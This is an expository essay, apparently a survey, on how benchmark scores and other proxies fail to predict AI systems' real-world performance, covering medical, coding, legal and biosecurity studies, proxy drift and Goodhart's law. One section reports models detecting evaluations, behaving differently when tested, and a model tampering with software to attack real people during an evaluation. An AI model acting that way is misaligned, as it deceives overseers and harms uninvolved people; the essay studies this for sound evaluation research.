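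Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between exam and patient accuracy as modest, but the figures in the table give −0.06. With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence either way. GPT-4 often failed to respond to the real notes, so its 28% score may not reflect its medical knowledge.

The last column shows more predictive value than the researchers see in it. They compare its figures with those for all patient cases, which are not much lower, but all patient cases include the ones in the last column. A fairer comparison is with the cases whose matching questions the model got wrong. PMY MedLlama answered 75% of the questions correctly and was right on 45% of the matching cases. Its overall figure was 36%, so it must have been right on only about 9% of the other cases (0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.36). The same calculation gives 56%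 against 39% for Llama 3, but only 29% against 26% for GPT-4. MedQA was a reasonable guide to which cases most of these models would get right, but it was a poor guide to which model would do best.

Members of the public have to decide for themselves what to tell a chatbot, whereas a doctor has already selected the details in a patient record. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten invented medical scenarios, named the conditions that might be relevant, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website.

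Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

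Transcripts of the conversations help explain the drop. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the information the model needed. People then had to choose among the models' suggestions, only 34% of which were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly higher, so people were poor at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

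Two common kinds of test would not have predicted these failures. Bean, Payne and colleagues scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a score above 80% corresponded to a success rate below 20% among users. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than real people did. The simulation also only weakly predicted how well people chose what to do.

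The models in this trial date from 2024, and the participants read about symptoms instead of experiencing them. A newer model might ask better questions, but a higher exam score would not show that it does. Users with medical training don't necessarily benefit from a model either. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 randomised trial covering 244 completed cases, doctors with a language model had a median score of 76% per case and doctors without one had 74%. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8.

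### Code that passes its tests

Running a program's tests is one of the strictest forms of automatic scoring. But the maintainers who decide which changes a software project accepts want more than working code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared passing tests with meeting maintainers' standards.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, including 4 that had passed, and found none that a project could accept without changes. All 4 passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and 3 had missing or poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of them. The original developers had taken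 an average of 1.3 hours per task.

In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and they did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much maintainers' decisions vary.

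METR allowed for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, approval averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of their objections were about style, but others were that the change didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

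METR's study supports the conclusion that a 60% score on this benchmark doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues without help. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had only one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer can usually revise a rejected change. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the problems.

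Even acceptable code may not save time. In early 2025, when the best models could resolve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced developers working on their own projects. According to a summary by Dubach, 16 developers completed 246 tasks and believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

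METR (2026) later repeated the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger than it measured, because many of the developers and tasks with the most to gain were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. It calls its estimate "likely a bad proxy for the real productivity impact". The slowdown measured in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but the follow-up does not establish how much time they save. Observing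 people at work measures something closer to what evaluators care about, but the choice of who takes part and which tasks they submit can bias the result.

### What novices achieve in a laboratory

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities use high scores to predict harm instead of benefit. Some of these scores come from written tests such as WMDP, and by early 2025 models were doing very well on tests of this kind. METR (2026) mentions that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a novice who has a correct answer may still be unable to put it into practice.

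Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that modelled a procedure relevant to biosecurity. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without (6.6%).

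This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because so few people succeeded that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The language-model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers later combined all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

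Language models helped novices more clearly with written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and found a substantial benefit. The studies differ in several ways, but the contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that much of the difficulty lies in physical skill. Participants in that trial seem to have agreed, since both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, above any single language model.

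A low score on a written test may therefore be more informative than a high one, because a model that doesn't know the answers is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. That doesn't hold for a model that refuses to answer, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did on WMDP.

### From an exam score to a supervised legal product

Legal publishers sell research tools in which a language model answers questions using cases and statutes retrieved from a database. LexisNexis advertised its tool as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 preregistered queries. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

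The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the queries. The best of them, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of the queries accurately. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of them, so its hallucination rate alone would have made it look much more useful than it was.

The publishers relied on a design feature rather than a test score, reasoning that a tool which draws on authoritative documents would not make things up. But a citation can link to a real case that doesn't support the sentence it follows, so an advertisement about links could be true even if many of the answers were wrong. These tests are from 2024, and the products may have improved since.

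Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses the episode to illustrate a more general problem, which the paper expresses as a *non-composition principle*:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are inferences, and Warr means that there is enough evidence for an inference. C₂ ∘ C₁ means making inference C₁ and then C₂. In words, good evidence for each of two steps doesn't guarantee good evidence for the conclusion that someone reaches by taking both. (Chains of correlations can fail in a similar way.)

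Suppose a law firm is considering a research assistant built on a model with a high score on a legal exam. Lawyers will review every memo before it leaves the firm. Reynolds proposes comparing the two ends of such an argument on five features:

| Feature | Exam result | Supervised product |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | The model, a legal database, its instructions and the reviewing lawyers |
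| Population | Questions supplied with the relevant texts | Research requests that the firm receives |
| Conditions | The exam's prompt and scoring rules | Live searches and the firm's review procedure |
| Outcome | The answer matches a reference | The final memo has no serious defect |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

The exam differs from the firm's work in every feature, and each difference needs its own evidence. Two studies could accurately find that the model answers 90% of the exam questions correctly and that lawyers catch 99% of invented citations, yet the firm's memos could still be unreliable. If the search missed a decisive case on 20% of requests, lawyers who checked only the citations in front of them would not notice, and a fifth of the memos would be defective.

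Matching all five features still does not guarantee that better scores predict better results in use. Suppose (with invented numbers) that system A has a higher exam score than system B, and each drafts 100 memos. A's drafts contain 10 defects and B's contain 40. Lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%, so the firm applies that rate to both systems and predicts that 1 defect will remain in A's memos and 4 in B's. But 5 of A's defects are omitted cases that nobody notices, while its other 5 and all 40 of B's are invented citations that lawyers always catch. After review, A's memos therefore contain 5 defects and B's contain none.

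If review never adds defects and each memo has at most one, the firm needs to calculate

P(final defect | score) = P(draft defect | score) × P(missed | draft defect, score)

The 90% catch rate means that lawyers miss 10% of the defects in drafts, but this is an average over both systems. The firm can use that average only if lawyers are equally likely to miss a defect whatever the system's score, and here they aren't.

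The firm can avoid most of this by testing the product itself. In Reynolds's constructed example, a firm tries a fixed version on 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods. After review, 1 memo about termination clauses is defective, which puts the defect rate below 2.35% with 95% confidence, within the firm's limit of 3%. Of the memos about notice periods, 18 are defective, so the firm doesn't approve that use. The firm doesn't use the exam score in either decision. The trial also doesn't show that the exam predicts anything, because the firm tested only one product and has only one exam score to compare with defects.

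Reynolds accepts that this principle already fits within Kane's account of validity, which requires testing each step from a score to a decision. The principle is useful mainly because different organisations tend to produce the evidence for different steps, and nobody checks whether the steps fit together. It also helps to explain the results in medicine and software. In the trial with the public, the object measured changed from a model to a person using one, and in METR's studies the outcome changed from passing tests to satisfying a maintainer.

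### Choosing between systems with a poor predictor

Some proxies have predicted results in use fairly well. METR's maintainers also reviewed AI-written code that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and would have accepted it for only 1 of them. Failing the tests therefore predicted rejection well, although passing them was only weak evidence that a change was acceptable. Before its 2025 review, METR had estimated from other benchmark tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on work that takes a person an hour. That is close to the model's 38% test pass rate on real tasks that averaged 1.3 hours. The legal publishers were also right about the direction of the effect, because their tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without a legal database.

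A company that has already decided to use an AI system may only need to know which one to choose. METR says its results are not a reason to stop comparing models on benchmarks.

But the amount by which test scores overstate maintainers' approval varies between models, so a ranking is more reliable when the scores are far apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 tasks in METR's sample and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, and approval also rose a lot. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but approval hardly rose, because much of the improvement was in code that now worked but was still too poor in quality to accept. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost level, with 61 and 63 passes, though GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality. The benchmark was a good guide only when the gap in scores was large, as one would expect, because correlations fall among similar systems.

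Few studies have tested enough systems to show how often benchmark rankings match results in use. METR's study had five models, the trial with the public had three, and the comparison with patient records had seven and found no clear relation. Using a benchmark to decide which systems to try first seems reasonable, as long as those systems are then tested in use.

A ranking also can't show whether any of the systems is worth using. In the trial with the public, people who used any of the three chatbots were less likely to name a relevant condition than people who relied on their usual sources. On that measure, a health service would have done better to offer no chatbot than to offer the one with the best benchmark score.

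## Why can a proxy stop tracking its target when models change?

*Proxy drift* is a change over time in the relation between a proxy and its target. Because of drift, a proxy that worked when an evaluator checked it can be misleading a year later. Developers can cause drift by training a system to score well, but it also happens when nobody is trying to raise the score. For instance, a new model may format its answers differently, or a company may update the scorer.

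A score can fall because the proxy has drifted from its target or because the system has got worse. To tell which, an evaluator needs evidence about the target that doesn't come from the proxy.

### Working code that failed the check

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 50 easy problems from the programming site LeetCode. The answers were sent to the site's automatic checker exactly as the model had written them. The checker accepted 52% of the March version's answers but only 10% of the June version's.

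The June version had started to put a row of three marks before and after its code. Chat programs use these marks to display code neatly, but they aren't valid Python, so the checker rejected answers that contained them. Chen and colleagues then removed everything that wasn't code and tried again:

| Model and treatment | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as written | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, code only | 52% | 70% |
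| GPT-3.5, as written | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, code only | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's score fell sharply while its code apparently improved. The improvement is uncertain because, with 50 problems, the 95% interval for the 18-point rise runs from about −1 to 37 points, but the code had clearly not become much worse.

Whether the 10% was misleading depends on the target. If the target was skill at solving programming problems, the proxy no longer tracked it. But the prompt had asked for code only, and the 10% was accurate for a company whose software ran GPT-4's output directly, because that software would have stopped working.

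Formatting also affected other scores in the study. GPT-4's compliance with an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5% in the March version to 0.5% in the June version. The June version still used the brackets but capitalised the word inside them. On questions that required facts from several Wikipedia passages, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, seemingly in part because the March version wrote some right answers in a form that the surrounding program couldn't read.

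Many people took the study to mean that GPT-4 had got worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model can have a capability without showing it on a particular prompt. They found changes in behaviour but no evidence of lost capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism was strongest on a test that asked whether numbers were prime. *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (TechTalks, 2023) reports that the first version of the study used 500 numbers, all of them prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so accuracy fell sharply. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the drop disappeared.

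Chen and colleagues' later version of the test has 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's score still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about what guessing would achieve. But the June version had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of the fall came from the missing steps. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later said that evaluators needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability. The code results fit that explanation well, but the prime-test results are less conclusive because neither of Chen and colleagues' prompts got the June version to work through the problem.

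### Unequal scores for equal quality

Even if two systems format their answers correctly, a scorer may favour one of them. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, use a standard model from psychology that makes this problem easy to state:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score and ξ is the true amount of the target. The intercept α is the score a system would get if ξ were zero, the loading λ is how much the score rises when ξ rises by 1, and ε is random noise. *Measurement invariance* holds if systems with the same ξ have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. The strict definition requires the full distribution of scores to match, but equal α and λ across all systems are enough for comparing averages.

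Suppose that system A's true helpfulness is 70 and system B's is 65, and that λ is 0.8 for both. A's intercept is 10 and B's is 16, perhaps because B writes the longer answers that this particular scorer prefers. Over many answers the noise averages out, and the scores are

A: 10 + 0.8 × 70 = 66

B: 16 + 0.8 × 65 = 68

The scorer ranks the worse system first whenever that system's intercept advantage is larger than the loading times the better system's lead in helpfulness. Here, B's intercept advantage is 6 points and A's lead adds only 4 (0.8 × 5), so B ranks first. If A led by 20 points, its lead would add 16 points and A would rank first. A scorer can therefore rank systems correctly while they differ widely in helpfulness and fail once they become similar, even if its bias stays the same.

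An update can have the same effect on a single system. If A's developers make its answers longer and its intercept rises from 10 to 16, its score rises from 66 to 72 while its helpfulness stays at 70.

When two systems have different loadings, the same gain in helpfulness raises their scores by different amounts. A 10-point gain raises the score by 8 points with a loading of 0.8, but by only 5 with a loading of 0.5. If the loadings are equal but the intercepts may differ, which psychologists call *metric invariance*, an evaluator can compare how much the systems have improved but can't tell from their scores which is better.

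### Measuring how unequally a scorer treats systems

von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, looked for unequal treatment in the results of the 2023 WMT translation competition. They examined XCOMET, a trained scorer that had the best correlation with human ratings. For Chinese to English, an XCOMET score of 0.7 went with an average human rating of −5.2 for translations by the best of 15 systems, and −10.2 for translations by the worst. (The ratings subtract points for errors, so numbers closer to zero are better.)

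To put a number on the problem, the researchers fitted one rising curve that converts XCOMET scores into human ratings, using all the systems together. They then compared each system's predicted rating with the one people gave it. The results for four of the systems were:

| System | Human rating | Predicted from XCOMET | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.1 | −2.9 | −0.8 |
| GPT4-5shot | −2.3 | −2.8 | −0.5 |
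| ONLINE-M | −5.4 | −4.9 | +0.5 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.6 | −4.6 | +2.0 |

*System dependence* is the largest difference minus the smallest, here 2.0 − (−0.8), or 2.8 points. That is large, since the best and worst systems were only 4.5 points apart. XCOMET put the top two systems in the wrong order and moved NLLB-Greedy from 15th place to 12th. It still ordered 95 of the 105 pairs as people did, so anyone looking only at its pairwise accuracy of 90% would have had little sign of the problem.

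Some of the 2.8 points may be due to ordinary noise. Even if a scorer makes the same kinds of random error on every system's translations, the curve will underrate the best system and overrate the worst. This happens because a translation with a middling score is more likely to be a good one scored too low if it came from the best system, and a bad one scored too high if it came from the worst. The table shows this pattern, so the measure probably exaggerates the unfairness. But this kind of noise mostly cancels out over the 1,976 passages that XCOMET scored for each system, so it would not explain why XCOMET placed NLLB-Greedy above ONLINE-M even though people rated ONLINE-M more than a point higher.

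### Tests that psychologists made for people

Measurement invariance is especially doubtful when researchers give language models tests designed for people. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

Similar average scores for people and models are poor evidence that a test works for both. A personality questionnaire might include "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", with the second scored in reverse. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to every statement would score 4 on the first and 2 on the second, an average of 3. In one large human sample, average scores for different traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would look like a fairly typical person. Some models do give the same answer to opposite statements.

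A better check is whether questions whose answers are correlated in people also have correlated answers in models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies of personality tests in which they did not. The statistical factors in the models' answers were arbitrary and did not match the human ones.

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then looked at how the models behaved in related tasks. In the racism task, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people who differed only in race, and in the sexism task, they wrote reference letters for men and women. In both tasks, models that scored as less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more prejudice in their behaviour.

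This result doesn't directly test measurement invariance, and the tasks are proxies too. For example, the researchers measured sexism in the letters by counting stereotyped words. But a company that cited a low score on such a questionnaire as evidence of fair treatment would be relying on a relation that seems to hold for people and not for models.

### A new scorer under the old name

A scorer can change even if the systems it measures stay the same. Some online toxicity services have changed their scores over time, and companies that host language models can change an LLM judge, sometimes without renaming it.

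*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name, which the provider can redirect to an updated model. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. The study did not examine models as judges, but an evaluator who chose a judge by such a name could unknowingly have used two different models.

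A model's answers can differ between versions because of an update or by chance. Chen and colleagues measured the chance variation by asking each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version changed 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed, which is far more than chance would explain.

An evaluator who has kept the old outputs can regrade them to tell a change in the judge from a change in the systems. Suppose a judge gives system A an average of 70 in March and system B an average of 75 in June. If the judge gives A's saved answers an average of 76 in June, B is probably no better than A, and the apparent improvement came from the judge. Using a downloaded model as the judge avoids unannounced updates, but the systems it grades will keep changing.

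### When the questions reach the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks' questions and answers are available. A model that has memorised an answer doesn't have to work it out, so this contamination makes benchmark scores partly reflect recall rather than skill.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions by reasoning and has memorised the answers to a random 20%. It gets all of the memorised questions right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 68%. If the next version is no better at reasoning but has memorised half of the answers, it scores 80%. Memorisation also makes real differences look smaller. A model that could solve 70% by reasoning and had also memorised half would score 85%, only 5 points higher despite a 10-point difference in skill.

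Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing the newest easy problems on LeetCode. But a model can gain an advantage without having seen any of the test questions if its developers trained it on many similar ones. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed for an exam. The student has learned something, but their score now overstates how well they compare with others at anything else.

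### Judges that know less than the systems they grade

An LLM judge may also become unreliable because the systems it grades improve. Suppose a judge without an answer key solves 100 problems itself, gets 80 right, and passes every answer that matches its own. It will pass only 80 answers from a system that gets all 100 right, but all 100 from a system that makes exactly the same 20 mistakes as the judge. When systems are much weaker than the judge, most disagreements are the systems' mistakes, but once a system is better than the judge, most are the judge's mistakes.

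Real judges are less limited than this, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. For instance, a judge can check each step of a proof it could not have found. The risk is greatest when checking an answer is about as hard as working it out.

Evaluators can correct some of a judge's errors with a sample of reliable human labels, but Hardt's essay describes a limit on how many labels this can save. If the system being evaluated is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction method is no better than having twice as many human labels. In that case, an evaluation that needs 1,000 expert labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

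### Models that suspect a test

A language model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. The UK AI Security Institute discusses its tests of new models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one of these tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

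This figure doesn't show whether suspicion changed the model's behavior. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model sabotages 2% of tasks when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs but only 5% of ordinary ones, it will sabotage 2.3% of tasks in testing and 9.6% in ordinary use. But if it sabotages 2% of tasks whether or not it is suspicious, the test result is accurate even with the same 96% suspicion rate.

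Anthropic has published a figure that is closer to what evaluators need. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic examined the model's internal states during the company's own audits. In 43% of transcripts, the evidence suggested that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the effect made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

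The lack of such evidence has already led to a disagreement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI differ on whether newer models behaved better in tests because their training had improved or because they were aware of being evaluated.

Researchers could run an experiment to test whether a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. They would prepare two versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looked like ordinary work, and assign them at random. If the model was more suspicious of the first version and misbehaved less, they would have good evidence that suspicion improves its behaviour. Comparing suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones is less informative, because the most blatant temptations might cause both more suspicion and more misbehaviour, which would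 hide any restraint that suspicion produces.

A model's stated beliefs about a test don't reliably predict its behaviour. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tampered with software in an attempt to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

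Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model that would behave badly in ordinary use could behave well when it thinks someone is testing it.

### Can rankings survive when scores don't?

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and accepts most criticisms of them. But he argues they worked for a long time because rankings of models carried over to new data even when scores did not.

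The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. When researchers later followed the original procedure to collect a new test set, models' accuracy fell by 11–14%, equivalent to about five years of progress. Yet models that did better on the old test still tended to do better on the new one. In *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise very different. The main model designs of the ImageNet era ranked in the same order on both datasets.

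This evidence has limits. Better ImageNet scores did not consistently bring better results on several datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. *ImageNot* also trained every design on the same new images. Outsiders can't do that with a commercial language model, and they usually don't know what its developers trained it on.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried to remove differences in preparation. Before testing 61 openly available language models on each of 24 benchmarks, they gave every model the same extra training on that benchmark's practice questions. In terms of the linear model, this is an attempt to make the intercepts equal.

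The average rank correlation between benchmarks (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12% on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to have come from unequal preparation.

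None of these models had more than 14 billion parameters, and the smallest had only 70 million, which made many pairs easy to rank. The method also requires practice questions and access to the model. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to prepare models without a set of practice questions, and it also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together. Neither method would necessarily help if one model had memorised the test answers, since practice on similar questions doesn't give the other models those answers.

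Rankings that combine many tasks can be unstable even if no model changes. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average position on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A's average position is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two weak models join, finishing last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's positions are now 1, 1 and 4, which average 2. B's average is still 1.67, so B takes the lead. Hardt acknowledges that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way.

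A stable ranking is enough for someone choosing among several systems. Zhang and colleagues' rankings are most useful to developers who plan to train the chosen model for their own task. A company that will use a model as it is should compare the models without extra training, because what matters to it is how well prepared each model already is.

Even a stable ranking can't show whether the best system is good enough to use or safe enough to release. It also can't show how much models have improved in a year or whether a particular answer is right.

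A change reliably preserves rankings only if it affects all systems about equally. If an updated judge takes 5 points off every system's score, the order stays the same. But when GPT-4 began to add formatting marks to its code, a rival that didn't add them could have overtaken it without writing better programs.

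## What happens when a system is optimised for the proxy?

A score can become a worse measure of its target even when nobody tries to raise it, and it usually gets worse still when people do try. Training a model to score well optimises for the proxy, and selecting prompts or outputs by their scores has a similar effect. A developer who tries fifty prompts and keeps the one with the highest score is optimising for the score, and so is a company whose chatbot writes ten replies and sends the one that scores highest.

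People call this problem *Goodhart's law*. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. A later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The "target" here is the proxy, the number people try to raise. Both versions are too sweeping, since some measures remain useful after they become targets. The damage depends on why the proxy stops tracking what we care about.

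### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart, the mildest form, happens because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for whatever else raises it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height helps, so the team will probably be better than a random one, but some of the tallest candidates will be poor players.

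*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a rule that predicted damage from its readings in ordinary weather would fail in a hurricane.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't raise the target. Suppose informative answers tend to be long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that selecting for length may then produce longer answers that are no better. The heart drugs that suppressed extra beats without preventing deaths failed in a similar way.

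*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from those of the people using the proxy. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. In AI evaluation, the one with different goals could be a developer who wants a high place on a leaderboard, or the model itself.

### How much of the gain is real?

Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the regressional case has only two parts:

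P = T + E

Suppose the proxy score P is the sum of the target T and a random error E that is independent of T. Suppose also that T and E are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an output scores 4, T and E must add up to 4. Because they have the same distribution, each contributes 2 on average. Half of any expected gain in the proxy is therefore a gain in the target.

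The table shows what happens when a developer generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Outputs to choose from | Expected proxy gain | Expected target gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

When the target and the error are both normally distributed, the target's share of the gain in the proxy equals its share of the proxy's variance. If the error had three times the target's variance, only a quarter of the gain would be improvement in the target.

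In this model the score exaggerates the improvement, but stricter selection never makes the target worse. Every inexact measure exaggerates in this way, as Manheim and Garrabrant note, but an evaluator who knows the variances can correct for it. Halving every score would give the right expectations here, but it wouldn't improve the choice because the same output would still come first.

### When an extreme score is nearly all error

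Selection can do much worse if very large errors are more common than very large values of the target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines errors with a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is roughly heavy-tailed and height is not, which is why many people have ten times the average wealth but nobody is ten times the average height.

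The next table keeps the target normal, as before, but compares normal error with one kind of heavy-tailed error (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom). It gives the expected value of the target for an output with a particular score:

| Proxy score | Target if error is normal | Target if error is heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

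If the target value is normally distributed and the error is heavy-tailed, an output that scores 100 is probably no better than average. A score that high requires either an enormous target value, which is practically impossible, or an enormous error, which is only rare. The high score is therefore almost certainly due to error.

The expected target also falls as the score rises from 3 to 10. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this a strong Goodhart's law. It shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, the proxy and the target are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

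Kwa and colleagues prove that the gain in the target from selecting on the score shrinks to zero as the required score rises, provided that the error is independent of the target and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than usual). The target must also have a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. Heavy-tailed error alone is not enough, because if the target and the error had the same heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, each would still contribute half of a high score on average. If the error's tail is light enough, and the target is independent of the error and has no upper bound, stricter selection can raise the expected target without limit.

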